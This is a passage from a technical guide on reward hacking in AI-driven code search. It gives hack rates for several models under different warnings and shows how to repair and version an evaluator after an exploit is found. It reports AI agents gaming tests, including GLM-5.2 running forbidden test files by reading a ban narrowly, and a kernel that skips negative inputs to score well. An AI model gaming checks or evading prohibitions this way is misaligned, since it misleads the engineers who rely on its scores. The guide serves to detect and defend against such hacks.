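| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

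(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.) The general warning in the second column is the most realistic, because an engineer can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet. It roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase was only 11 runs and could be chance.

Some of the runs without a warning hardly count as hacks. The notice in the folder explains what the files are but doesn't forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The specific prohibitions are a clearer test, but they didn't always work. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files didn't forbid running them.

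Li and colleagues found in early experiments that agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, so the effect of a prohibition seems to vary with the task and the model. A warning takes one sentence and is worth including, but it can't replace removing the files and doesn't prevent accidental errors.

### Repairing an evaluator during a search

If an engineer finds a flaw in the evaluator after the search has begun, fixing it is not enough, because the database still holds scores from the faulty version. Suppose a search for a faster kernel tests candidates only on positive inputs, and one candidate skips the work for negative numbers. The engineer adds three tests, including one with negative inputs, and calls the new evaluator version 2. A valid kernel's score is its speedup, and an invalid kernel's score is the fraction of tests it fails, made negative.

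| Program | Parent | Change | Version 1 score | Version 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Starting program | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | A | Reads memory in larger blocks | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| C | A | Skips negative numbers | 3.00 | −0.25 |
| D | C | Unrolls a loop | 3.30 | −0.25 |
| E | D | Handles negative numbers again | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| F | B | Merges two steps | 1.30 | 1.30 |

If the engineer installed version 2 but kept the old scores, D would stay in first place with 3.30. It would keep becoming a parent, and most of its children would inherit the shortcut and fail. Rescoring only D wouldn't be enough either, because C would then take first place.

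After a full rescore, E is the best program. C and D depend on the exploit, so the engineer should remove them from the pool of parents. E descends from both but no longer uses the exploit, so deleting every descendant of C would have thrown away the best valid kernel. The engineer should still read E's code in case it contains a remnant of the exploit that version 2 doesn't detect.

If a repair to the evaluator loosens a check, rejected candidates need rescoring too, so the database should keep their code. Rescoring 6,000 candidates at ten seconds each takes about 17 hours on one machine, or 50 minutes on 20. If only the correctness tests have changed, programs that still pass can keep their old timings, but a new timer or baseline requires measuring everything again.

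Before the rescore, the engineer should add the exploit to the invalid controls and run all the controls on the new version, because one repair can undo another. In the KernelBench experiment in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, the fixer found on its own that a defence was blocking honest kernels and corrected it, after which 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed. Two rounds later, it had re-imported the faulty defence from other tasks, and the pass rate was back to 0%. A single honest kernel that used the blocked function would have revealed this. The researchers could trace the changes because they scored the same saved set of attacks and honest kernels with every version.

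Each stored score needs a label for the evaluator version that produced it. The version should cover everything that can affect a score, including the tolerances, the rule for generating inputs, the baseline, the compiler and the graphics driver. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* often stopped a search, changed its set-up and started again, and one said that "telling my experiments apart is really difficult".

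Scores from different versions of an evaluator can't be compared, even if the change seems small. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scored 40.3% on version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench and 47.2% on version 1.1, while Kimi K3 scored 19.0% on version 1.0 and 42.5% on version 1.1. Someone who compared Astra's score on version 1.0 with Kimi's on version 1.1 would conclude that Kimi was better, even though Astra scored higher on both versions.

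Rescoring old programs doesn't correct a model trained with reinforcement learning, because rewards for the exploit have already changed its weights. If engineers saved copies of the model during training, they can have each copy write new programs and score these with the repaired evaluator. They can then resume training from the last copy that rarely used the exploit.
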